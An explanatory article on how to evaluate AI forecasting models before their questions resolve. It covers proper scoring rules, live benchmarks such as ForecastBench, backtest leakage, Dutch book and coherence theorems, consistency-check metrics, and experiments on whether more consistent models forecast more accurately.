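# Evaluating AI forecasts before the forecast questions resolve

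## Why AI forecasts are hard to grade in time

AI forecasting means using AI systems to estimate the probabilities of future events. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. People now use them to forecast elections, interest rates, epidemics and wars. The usual way to judge such a system is to wait and compare its forecasts with what happens. For many of the most important forecasts, that wait is longer than the system's useful life.

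Suppose a health ministry asks a model how likely it is that a new influenza pandemic will begin by the end of 2036, and the model answers 30%. The ministry must decide the size of a vaccine contract this month, and a 30% risk would justify a much larger contract than a 5% risk. A pandemic in 2029 would resolve the question early, but it can't resolve "no" until the end of 2036. Events this month are unlikely to show whether 30% was a good estimate.

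### What a score measures

A forecast question concerns a future event and has a stated date and rules for deciding the answer. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) gives each question a title, a body with detailed criteria and a date. The criteria need the most care. A ministry asking about a pandemic, for example, would have to name the body that declares one and define when it begins, or two honest people could look at the same events in 2031 and disagree about the answer.

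A forecast question resolves when its answer becomes known and someone records it. Some questions never resolve because events turn out not to fit the wording, and the organisers annul them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) gives an estimated annulment rate of 3.9% for its own machine-written questions and a historical rate of about 8% for Metaculus, a large public forecasting site.

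The answer to the ministry's question will be yes or no, but the forecast is a probability, so a forecast of 30% can't be simply right or wrong. One standard for judging a forecaster is calibration, which means that about 30% of the events it gives a 30% chance should happen. But a forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. If it rains in a town on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A forecaster who could identify the quarter of days when the chance of rain is 90%, and gave 10% on the rest, would also be perfectly calibrated and far more informative.

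The usual measure that separates the two is the Brier score, named after G. W. Brier, who wrote about verifying probability forecasts in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950. It is (f − o)², the squared difference between the forecast probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. In the rainy town, the constant forecaster averages 0.21 and the better one averages 0.09.

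Here are two invented forecasters on the same three questions.

| Question | Outcome | Cautious forecast | Score | Bold forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut rates at its next meeting? | No (0) | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Will the incumbent win the by-election? | Yes (1) | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Will the bill pass by June? | No (0) | 60% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.81 |
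| Average | | | 0.163 | | 0.274 |

Both forecasters were on the right side of 50% twice and on the wrong side once. The bold one still scores worse than someone who always forecasts 50%, because the scoring rule penalizes a confident miss so heavily.

Squaring the difference makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects its best score when it states the probability it believes. If the forecaster believes the probability is p and states f, its expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The choice of f affects only the first term, which is zero only when f equals p, so stating any other number worsens the expected score.

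The plain distance between forecast and outcome is not a proper score, because it can reward forecasters for reporting something other than what they believe. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, shows that the expected distance is p + f(1 − 2p), where p is the probability the forecaster believes and f is the one they report. This is a straight line in f, so the expected distance is always lowest at an extreme forecast. A forecaster who believes 30% expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% and only 0.30 for reporting 0%. Properness is easy to lose by accident. In the same post, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced a more readable 0-to-100 scale based on the square root of the Brier score, which they at first described as proper. They withdrew that claim in March 2026 after readers pointed out that, for a single question, the scale reduces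 to the plain distance.

### Why one outcome says almost nothing

The ministry might also have a human adviser who puts the chance of a pandemic at 10%, compared with the model's 30%. If 2036 ends without a pandemic, the adviser will have given a probability of 0.9 to what happened and the model 0.7. If the ministry started with no preference between the two, Bayes' rule implies that its confidence that the adviser had the better forecast should rise from 50% to only 56% after ten years of waiting. A pandemic would be more informative, but it would still leave a 25% chance that the adviser was the better forecaster and was unlucky.

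It can take many resolved questions to show which of two forecasters is better. Suppose the true chance of "yes" is 30% on each of many unrelated questions, and a model always forecasts 30% while an adviser always forecasts 10%. The model's probabilities are exactly right, but the adviser gets the better score whenever a question resolves "no", which happens 70% of the time. The model does better only on average, with an expected Brier score of 0.21 against the adviser's 0.25 (lower is better). The difference between their scores varies so much from question to question that it takes around 84 questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Two good forecasters will usually disagree by much less than 20 percentage points, and telling them apart can then take hundreds or thousands of questions.

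*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced an ongoing test of AI and human forecasters, reports confidence intervals of about 0.02 on either side of a score averaged over 498 forecasts. With 6,389 forecasts, the margin fell to about 0.006. These counts somewhat overstate the amount of evidence, since many of the forecasts concern the same question at different dates.

Questions that depend on one another provide less evidence of a forecaster's skill than the same number of independent questions, and they make a ranking easier to game. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster in 2023 who thinks the next US presidential election is a toss-up and faces a long list of questions about American politics in 2025. The forecaster could pick a candidate and answer every question as though that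 candidate had won. This has a 50% chance of failing completely, but if the guess is right, the forecaster will probably rank first. Under a proper scoring rule, reporting honest probabilities maximizes the expected score, but it doesn't necessarily maximize the chance of ranking first.

### The live test and its price

Paleka, Goel and colleagues call live testing the gold standard for judging a forecaster. In a live test, evaluators ask the forecaster questions that are still open, record its answers, wait for the questions to resolve, and then score the answers. The forecaster cannot get the outcomes from its training data or a search engine, because they do not exist yet when it answers.

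ForecastBench's organisers release a new set of questions every two weeks, and in the original design Karger and colleagues gave the AI teams only 24 hours to answer. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, and from similar forecasting sites. The rest come from data series such as conflict counts and share prices, and each question based on a data series requires forecasts at eight horizons, from 7 to 3,650 days. Nobody can score the longest-horizon forecasts made in 2024 before 2034.

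While market questions are still open, the organisers give each forecast a provisional score, its squared distance from the latest crowd estimate. This is a reasonable stopgap because crowd estimates tend to become more accurate as the resolution date approaches. But the provisional score measures agreement with the crowd, so a system that merely repeated the market price would score very well.

A new model cannot be graded on the day it comes out. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explained in the autumn of 2025 that they wait 50 days before adding a model to the ForecastBench table, because their analysis showed that a reliable estimate needs about that many days of predictions. The wait is this long even though the test consists largely of short-term questions and is nearly all automated.

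A leading AI model now stays in the lead for about 50 days. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a capabilities index that gives each model one number. According to its July 2026 data insight, 17 models held first place between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. OpenAI's GPT-5 led the index for 61 days, from August 7 to October 7, 2025. It first took part in ForecastBench on August 31, and Bastani and colleagues scheduled it to appear in the table 50 days later, on October 20, when another model already led Epoch's index.

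The seven-week figure slightly exaggerates the turnover. Epoch counts any increase in the index, however small, as a change of leader, and notes that some leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. Its table suggests that GPT-5 lost first place to GPT-5 Pro, from the same company, by 150.00 points to 150.48. Many users also keep a model for months after it loses first place, and its record is some evidence about how its successor will perform. Still, the ministry's question has ten years to run. If the recent pace held, roughly 75 more models would have led the index before the question resolved, and the grade would apply to a model that probably no one had used for years.

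Some tests shorten the wait, but only by using questions that resolve quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, describes a preliminary table that includes a system once 225 of its questions from data series have resolved, typically about ten days after submission. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes *Polymarket-Sim*, a live test with 30 new questions a day from the prediction market Polymarket. All are due to resolve the next day, so the whole cycle takes two or three days. A record on next-day questions is relevant to a forecast for 2036 only to the extent that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting, which these quick tests cannot measure.

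### Delay and difficulty

AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of judging AI work that people cannot readily check. They usually worry about work that is too difficult to check, such as a program too long for anyone to read or an argument in a field where few people could spot the mistake. Forecasts for 2036 are also hard to check, but because their outcomes are years away, and methods for checking difficult work do little about that delay.

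Anyone with a newspaper can grade an answer to the ForecastBench question "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?" once the date has passed. Until then, even the best-informed engineer can only offer another forecast. A very hard proof, by comparison, may be checkable today. If it is written in a formal language, a program can verify each step in an afternoon, even when hardly any living mathematician could follow the whole proof.

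When an answer is hard to grade because the question is difficult, an overseer can split the work into smaller parts, hire a specialist, or have a second AI system look for errors. These methods can bring the overseer closer to the right answer because it already exists. When the outcome is still in the future, the overseer can only check the reasoning behind the forecast. This is worth doing, since the reasoning may rest on a false claim or a calculation error. But persuasive reasoning doesn't show that a forecast is accurate. One careful analyst can argue for 5% and another for 30% without either making a mistake that a third could identify.

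In a slow-feedback domain, the outcome that would show whether a judgment was right arrives years later or never. Long-range policy involves many such judgments. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues observe that long-term questions are very important for decisions, but that getting the true answers in time to evaluate a forecaster is infeasible. The outcome never arrives when a question is conditional and its condition fails. For example, the ministry might ask how many people a pandemic would kill under the larger contract, then sign the smaller one. The question would then never have an answer to score.

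### Two substitutes for waiting

Two methods are meant to grade a forecaster without waiting for new questions to resolve. A consistency check asks the forecaster several logically related questions and measures how far its answers fail to fit together. If the model gives 30% to a pandemic by the end of 2036 and 40% to one by the end of 2032, its answers are inconsistent, because every pandemic that begins by 2032 also begins by 2036. The check tests coherence, the agreement of a set of probabilities with the laws of probability, and requires no outcomes. A backtest asks about events that have already resolved, and the forecaster is meant to use only what was known at an earlier date. The main threat to a backtest is leakage, any route by which information from after that date reaches the forecaster and improves its score. The organisers of a backtest have to keep the answers from the forecaster,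 which is unnecessary in a live test because the events haven't happened yet.

Testing a forecaster on past events depends on two dates. The as-of date is the past date from which the forecaster is supposed to be forecasting. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasters, tells the AI system to "treat this as today" and forbids it to use any memory of how the event turned out. But instructions cannot remove knowledge the model already has, so the training cutoff also matters. This is the date after which a model's training data is said to contain nothing. Organisers try to set the as-of date after the cutoff, so that the model has no outcome to remember. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), for example, poses all 287 of its questions as of July 1, 2026, after the cutoffs of every model it tests. This works only if the stated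 cutoff is accurate, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues warn against relying on it, because developers publish the date to tell users how fresh a model's knowledge is and don't promise that the training data contains nothing later.

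## What theory says about coherence and accuracy

A consistency check can be evidence about accuracy only if inconsistent forecasts are also less accurate, and in one limited sense they always are. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it won't. The two probabilities add up to 120% instead of 100%. Before the bank meets, we can already show that the model will score worse than it had to, and calculate by how much.

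### A guaranteed loss of money

The oldest argument for coherence is about betting. Treat each of the model's probabilities as the price at which it would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If the model gives 60% to a rate cut and 60% to no cut, it would pay $1.20 for the two tickets. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the model loses 20 cents whatever the bank decides. If its probabilities added up to less than 100%, an opponent could buy both tickets from it for less than the $1 they are certain to pay. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss a Dutch book.

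The Dutch book argument goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, in 1937. According to *Dutch Book Arguments* (Vineberg, 2016), Ramsey mentioned the danger of a guaranteed loss only in passing, and philosophers have since argued a good deal about what he meant to show.

A Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, exists against a set of probabilities if and only if those probabilities break the laws of probability. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) treats both directions of this result as the mathematical premise of the Dutch book argument. The "only if" direction matters because, if coherent forecasters could also face a sure loss, avoiding one would be no reason to be coherent.

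However, a language model that answers a question hasn't offered to bet on it, and a ministry may not care whether a hypothetical bookmaker could profit from betting against its model. A later argument leads to the same conclusion without any bets.

### A guaranteed loss of accuracy

If the bank cuts, the model's Brier loss is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 for its 60% on a cut and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 for its 60% on no cut, a total of 0.52. If the bank doesn't cut, the two losses swap and the total is again 0.52. A forecaster that said 50% to both questions would lose 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. The 50/50 forecast therefore dominates the 60/60 forecast, meaning that it scores better whatever happens.

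Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower total loss in every possible outcome. They also proved that no other set matches or beats a coherent set in every outcome. De Finetti had begun this line of work with the squared score. Dennis Lindley extended it to many other scores in 1982, but his result applied to a transformed version of the forecasts, which made it hard to interpret. The 2007 result applies to the forecasts themselves.

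In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce used dominance to argue that someone who wants accurate beliefs should avoid incoherent ones, because they are less accurate than they need to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* distinguishes arguments like Joyce's, which appeal only to the quality of the beliefs, from Dutch book arguments, which appeal to the results of acting on them.

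For two questions, the proof can be drawn on a square. The horizontal axis is the probability of a cut and the vertical axis is the probability of no cut, so the model's forecast is the point (0.6, 0.6). Only two corners of the square are possible outcomes, (1, 0) for a cut and (0, 1) for no cut. By Pythagoras' theorem, the total Brier loss is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the actual outcome. The coherent forecasts are the points whose coordinates add up to 1, which form the straight line between those two corners.

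The nearest point on that line to the original forecast of (0.6, 0.6) is the repaired forecast of (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The shortest path to a line meets it at a right angle, so the two forecasts and either corner form a right-angled triangle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the original forecast to either corner is 0.02 + 0.50 = 0.52, where 0.50 is the squared distance from the repaired forecast. Moving to the line therefore reduces the squared distance by 0.02 whatever the bank does.

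With more questions, or other logical relations between them, the line becomes a solid shape. De Finetti showed that the coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of the corners that represent possible outcomes. For the model that gives 40% to a pandemic by 2032 and 30% to one by 2036, there are three such corners (a pandemic by 2032, one between 2032 and 2036, or none), and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The nearest point in the triangle is 35% for both dates, at a squared distance of 0.005. Moving the forecast there reduces its total squared error by 0.005 if a pandemic begins by 2032 or never begins, and by 0.105 if one begins in between. Because the triangle is convex, moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest point brings it closer to every corner and reduces the squared error by at least the squared distance moved.

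Under a proper score, no other set of forecasts can dominate a coherent set by doing at least as well in every outcome. A coherent set matches some assignment of probabilities to the possible outcomes, and under that assignment its expected score is better than that of any other set. A set that did at least as well in every outcome would have an expected score at least as good, which contradicts this.

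The theorem requires a finite list of questions and a total loss that is the sum of the losses on each. The score must be continuous and strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. For scores other than Brier's, Predd and colleagues replaced squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a kind of distance derived from the scoring rule, and the same geometric argument works. If the score isn't proper, the theorem can fail. For example, if the loss is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the incoherent 60/60 forecast loses 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 whatever happens, the same as the coherent 50/50 forecast.

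The guarantee covers the total loss, not the loss on each answer. If the bank does cut, the repair raises the loss on the first question from 0.16 to 0.25 and lowers the loss on the second from 0.36 to 0.25. Someone who cares about only one question can therefore end up worse off. An incoherent pair of answers shows that something is wrong, but not which answer is at fault.

### Turning a sure loss into a measurement

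A Dutch book shows that a model's forecasts are incoherent but doesn't measure how incoherent they are. If a bookmaker used the model's probabilities as fixed prices, an opponent could sell it any number of ticket pairs, so its losses would have no limit whether the model gave a statement and its negation 60% each or 50.1% each. To measure the degree of incoherence, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues replaced the fixed-price bookmaker with a logarithmic market maker, a type of automated trader that the economist Robin Hanson introduced. It changes its prices as people trade with it. A trader who moves the price of a statement from p₀ to p₁ receives ln p₁ − ln p₀ dollars if the statement proves true and ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₀) if it proves false, and so loses money by moving the price the wrong way.

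The arbitrage metric is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee against a market maker whose opening prices are the forecaster's probabilities. In the example, the trader moves the price of a cut from 0.6 to some p, and the price of no cut from 0.6 to 1 − p. If the bank cuts, the profit from both markets is

(ln p − ln 0.6) + (ln p − ln 0.4) = 2 ln p − ln 0.24.

If it doesn't, the profit is

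(ln(1 − p) − ln 0.4) + (ln(1 − p) − ln 0.6) = 2 ln(1 − p) − ln 0.24.

Raising p increases one profit and reduces the other, so the guaranteed profit is highest where they are equal, at p = 0.5. It is then ln 0.25 − ln 0.24 = 0.041, or about four cents. For a forecaster that gives a to an event and b to its negation, the same steps lead to

V(a, b) = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This is zero when a + b = 1. For answers of 50% and 60% it is 0.010, so halving the excess over 100% cuts the metric to about a quarter. The metric is also more sensitive near certainty. Answers of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is also ten points from 100%, but the metric is 0.057. The higher value seems right because an answer of 89% implies 11% for the opposite event, which is eleven times the 1% given, while the difference between 50% and 60% is modest.

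The trader's profit equals the improvement in the forecaster's logarithmic score, a proper score based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the guaranteed four cents is also a guaranteed accuracy gain of 0.041. With the Brier score, the definition would give 0.02, the squared distance from the 60/60 forecast to the line of coherent forecasts. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) generalizes this approach, measuring incoherence as the loss between a set of beliefs and the nearest coherent set.

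### Allowing for noise

Language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that puts an election candidate at 48% on one run and 50% on another. Strictly, those answers are incoherent and a Dutch book exists. A test with no tolerance would fail practically every forecaster, so it couldn't rank them. The arbitrage metric for the two runs is only 0.0004, so differences this small add little to the metric's average over many questions. To count failures, the researchers had to choose a threshold, and they set it at 0.01, which is roughly the metric's value for answers of 50% and 60%.

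Their frequentist metric builds the noise in from the start. Imagine a forecaster with a perfect simulator of the world that it can run only n times for each question. It reports the share of runs in which the event happens. By chance, its estimates scatter around the true probability p with variance p(1 − p)/n, so even this forecaster's answers to a question and its negation won't add up to exactly 100%. The metric compares the discrepancy with the scatter to be expected:

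v = |a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001).

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when the answers are 0% or 100%. Multiplying v by √n gives the number of standard deviations between the answers and coherence. Paleka and colleagues set n at 400 and count a failure at 2.58 standard deviations (v = 0.129), the usual cut-off for 99% confidence. The 60/60 model has a v of 0.288, which is almost six standard deviations from coherence.

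| Answers to a question and its negation | Total | Arbitrage metric (fails at 0.01) | Frequentist metric (fails at 0.129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 51% | 101% | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 50% and 60% | 110% | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 60% and 60% | 120% | 0.041 | 0.288 |
| 89% and 1% | 90% | 0.057 | 0.303 |

The researchers chose the figure of 400 runs to set how strict the check would be. They didn't estimate how noisy any actual model is, so a failure may reflect random scatter or a stable contradiction. Both reduce accuracy, but averaging the answers from several runs would reduce only the scatter. It wouldn't correct a model that reliably gives a 60% chance to an event happening and 60% to it not happening.

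### The ten checks

Negation is the simplest of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use. In the table, F(P) is the probability the forecaster gives for P. The forecaster answers each question separately.

| Check | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q), where Q is P in other words |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q), where P implies Q |
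| AndOr | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) |
| And | F(P and Q) is no higher than F(P) or F(Q), and no lower than F(P) + F(Q) − 1 or 0 |
| Or | F(P or Q) is no lower than F(P) or F(Q), and no higher than F(P) + F(Q) or 1 |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) |
| Cond | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) |
| CondCond | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) |
| ExpEvidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) |

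Some of these checks are less strict than the equations and allow a wide range of answers. If a forecaster gives 60% to P and 70% to Q, any probability from 30% to 60% for both together passes the And check.

The last three checks in the table use conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another happens. Suppose the health ministry's model forecasts a 30% chance of a pandemic by 2036 and a 50% chance that, if one begins by then, it kills more than a million people. Its forecast for a pandemic that begins by 2036 and kills more than a million should then be 15%. If that forecast is 25%, the arbitrage metric is 0.016 and the model fails the Cond check. CondCond extends the check to a third event.

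ExpEvidence, short for expected evidence, concerns what a forecaster would think after learning something. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance of a pandemic by 2036 and a 20% chance that a new flu strain will spread between people by the end of next year. It puts the chance of a pandemic at 70% if the strain spreads and 20% if it doesn't. Weighting these two forecasts by how likely each case is gives 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%, which matches its overall forecast. If it had said 70% and 35%, its forecast would rise above 30% whether or not the strain spread, so it should already be higher than 30%.

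If the condition of a conditional question is not met, the trader's bet on it is void and its loss counts as zero. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) reports that the betting and scoring definitions of coherence still agree when conditional questions are included. It also reports that the same forecasts count as coherent under Brier's score and under other bounded, continuous and strictly proper scores.

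This assumes that the questions are related in the way the check requires, which depends on their wording. If the question about "no cut" resolves yes only when the bank leaves rates unchanged, a rate rise makes the answers to both the "cut" and "no cut" questions no, and an honest forecaster's probabilities should add up to less than 100%. Paleka and colleagues had a language model write the related questions and used another model call to reject sets whose resolution criteria didn't fit. Any faulty sets that got through would penalize forecasters that read the criteria carefully.

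### Checks over time

Asking the same question on different dates can also reveal incoherence. A forecaster that knows its 30% forecast will rise to 40% next month should say 40% now. More precisely, today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts it might give later, weighted by their probabilities. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The property follows from the same reasoning as ExpEvidence, except that the forecaster receives the news instead of being asked to suppose it.

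The condition applies to the average change in a forecast, not the most likely change. Suppose a pandemic has a 30% chance of starting within ten years, and is equally likely to start in any year that begins without one. If it starts in the first year, which has a probability of about 3.5%, the forecast rises to 100%. Otherwise the forecast should fall to about 27.5%, because only nine years remain. The forecast will almost certainly fall, but the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 30%. So a steady decline on one question is not evidence of a fault, and an evaluator needs many questions to detect an average drift in the forecasts.

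The philosopher David Lewis used a Dutch book to argue that people should plan to revise their beliefs by conditioning on the evidence, which means adopting the probability they previously gave supposing that evidence. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through an example of a bettor who breaks this rule. The bettor sells a wager for 50 cents and, after the evidence arrives, buys it back for 60 cents. A side bet returns 8 cents of the difference if the evidence arrives and costs 2 cents if it doesn't, so the bettor loses 2 cents in every case.

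Economists have turned the martingale property into statistical tests. Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, note that under a squared-error score, the best forecast is the expected value of the outcome given what the forecaster knows. So if forecasts are optimal, a later forecast is an unbiased stand-in for the outcome. An evaluator with January and June forecasts for many questions can fit a line that predicts the June forecast from the January one. Optimal forecasts would give an intercept of zero and a slope of one, apart from sampling error. A positive intercept and a slope of 0.7 would mean that the January forecasts were too extreme, because the June forecasts tend to be less extreme.

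Patton and Timmermann derived other conditions that can be checked without outcomes. Forecasts made closer to the event should vary more, because they reflect more information, and the average squared revision should grow with the time between the two forecasts. They applied their tests, some of which do use outcomes, to the US Federal Reserve's internal forecasts of growth and inflation. The tests detected departures from optimality that conventional regressions often missed.

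These tests could be useful for a question about 2036, since they can be run as soon as the June forecast is made. But they need the same forecaster on both dates, and AI models don't stay in use for long. A model with no access to news has little reason to change its answer, and would pass by repeating it. The tests make more sense for systems that search for new information before each forecast.

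### What coherence cannot rule out

An incoherent forecaster must have some minimum error, but being coherent doesn't limit how inaccurate a forecaster can be. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that says 50% to everything passes Paraphrase, Negation and ExpEvidence. It also passes Consequence, AndOr, And and Or, for a total of seven of the ten checks. It fails But and the two checks that multiply conditional probabilities. For example, Cond requires a probability of 50% × 50% = 25% that both events happen, but the forecaster says 50%, which gives an arbitrage metric of 0.069. Its Brier score is 0.25 every time, which it can get without knowing anything about the questions.

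A forecaster can pass every consistency check and still do far worse than the incoherent 60/60 model. Suppose a model gives 90% to a rate cut and 10% to no cut, when the true chances are 10% and 90%. Its answers add up to 100%, so both metrics are zero. If the bank doesn't cut, the model's total loss on the two questions is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. If the bank does cut, the loss is only 0.02. The average loss is 1.46, almost three times the 60/60 model's 0.52. The theorem shows only that some coherent forecast beats 60/60, not that every coherent forecast does.

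Perfectly coherent forecasts can have any average Brier score from 0 to 1. A forecaster could pick one possible future and give 100% to everything true in it and 0% to everything false. These forecasts are coherent because they match a possible set of answers. If the questions are unrelated apart from each having a negation, there is another possible future in which every answer is reversed. In that future, the forecaster scores 1, the worst possible Brier score, on every question.

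Checks over time have the same weakness. Patton and Timmermann note that optimal forecasts of an artificial series unrelated to the real one would pass their test on the variance of forecasts. A forecaster with a detailed, consistent but wrong picture of the world revises its beliefs just as smoothly as one with the right picture. Paleka and colleagues' measurements suggest that more coherent models are more accurate. If they are, the reason must be something about the models, since the laws of probability don't require it.

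The ministry's model gives a 30% chance of a pandemic by 2036, and its human adviser gives 10%. If the model also gives 70% to no pandemic and the adviser gives 90%, both pass the negation check. More questions might show that one forecaster's forecasts are inconsistent elsewhere. But 30% and 10% can each be part of a coherent set of forecasts, so if both forecasters are careful to keep their forecasts coherent, consistency checks give the ministry no reason to prefer either.

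## Whether more consistent models forecast better

A forecaster can obey the laws of probability perfectly and still be badly wrong, so only experiments can show whether consistent models also tend to be accurate. The first experiments with consistency checks were meant only to catch mistakes in answers that nobody could grade.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) starts with chess, which programs play far better than any person. Rotating a board without pawns or castling leaves the game the same, yet rotating or mirroring some positions changed one program's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. A novice who can't tell which of the two estimates is wrong can still tell that at least one of them is.

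Fluri and colleagues gave forecasting questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. For 52.6% of the questions, GPT-3.5-turbo's probabilities for an event and its negation added up to a total more than 20 percentage points away from 100%. For GPT-4, this happened on only 10.9% of the questions. GPT-4 improved less on a check of conditional probabilities, with serious violations on 58.8% of the question sets, compared with 68.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The events had not happened yet, so nobody could tell whether the more consistent model also forecast better.

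### Ten checks against known outcomes

Paleka and colleagues made that comparison in 2024, using questions that had already resolved. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. A language model wrote another 1,000 from news articles about events in July and August 2024. Questions based on a news report tend to have the answer "yes", so the model also swapped people, places or organisations to create similar questions with less predictable answers. An AI search service looked up the outcomes, with an error rate below 5% in the researchers' tests. All the events happened after the stated training cutoffs of the models tested.

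The researchers then needed sets of logically related questions. A model can write a negation from a single question, but a check such as And needs two questions that someone might sensibly combine. A question about SpaceX's value and one about Sri Lanka's rice harvest, for example, would make a poor pair. To avoid such pairs, the researchers had a language model score 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance and kept the highest-scoring ones. Most forecasters answered 500 sets for each of the ten checks, 200 from the forecasting sites and 300 from the news questions. OpenAI's o1-preview answered only 50 per check because it was expensive to run.

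The eight language models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of OpenAI's early reasoning models. Most were tested twice, once answering directly and once after writing out their reasoning, and a second version of GPT-4o brought the total to 15 forecasters. None could search for news. The researchers left out any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, because forecasters that were both very inaccurate and very inconsistent would have made the relationship look stronger than it is.

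The table gives the correlation between each forecaster's average violation and its Brier score. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Arbitrage metric, site questions | Arbitrage metric, news questions | Frequentist metric, site questions | Frequentist metric, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
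| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Inconsistency on the Cond and CondCond checks, which multiply conditional probabilities, has a correlation of at least 0.69 with forecast error in every column. For Negation, the simplest check, the correlation is 0.60 on the site questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters whose answers to a question and its negation were less consistent tended to be slightly more accurate. An evaluator who had only the negation check would not know whether to expect a positive or negative correlation on a new set of questions.

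The difference may arise because a model can do well on Negation and Paraphrase by keeping its forecasts close to 50%, which doesn't help much on the conditional checks. To pass Cond, it must account to some extent for how the events are related, which is also useful for forecasting them.

### General ability as a rival explanation

A better model may be better at everything, making both fewer logical errors and more accurate forecasts. The health ministry would then learn nothing from a consistency check that it couldn't learn from an ordinary exam. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with each model's error rate on the college-level questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news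 questions.

The arbitrage metric for all ten checks, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.49, is only slightly better than the exam. The frequentist metric and Cond beat the exam more clearly. But the researchers could only approximately match exam scores to their forecasters, which probably weakened the exam's correlation.

All of these correlations come from at most 14 forecasters, because the researchers excluded the worst ones. Even if those 14 had been independent, a measured correlation of 0.62 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.87, and a measured 0.49 with anything from just below zero to about 0.8. They were not independent, since several of the models appear more than once. The table also contains 40 correlations for individual checks, so the highest, 0.92, is likely to be partly luck. The conditional checks have stronger support than that one correlation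 provides, but only because they did well on both question sets and with both metrics.

The Brier score also depends on how much a model knows about recent events, which is another source of error. A strong model with an early training cutoff can score worse than a weaker model with a later one. This affects the correlations for both MMLU and consistency.

OpenAI's o1-mini was one of the better reasoning models of 2024, but it failed the negation check on 58% of the sets from the forecasting sites and the paraphrase check on 56%. Paleka and colleagues also mention an earlier study of factual questions, which found little or no correlation between models' accuracy and whether they gave the same answer when a question was reworded.

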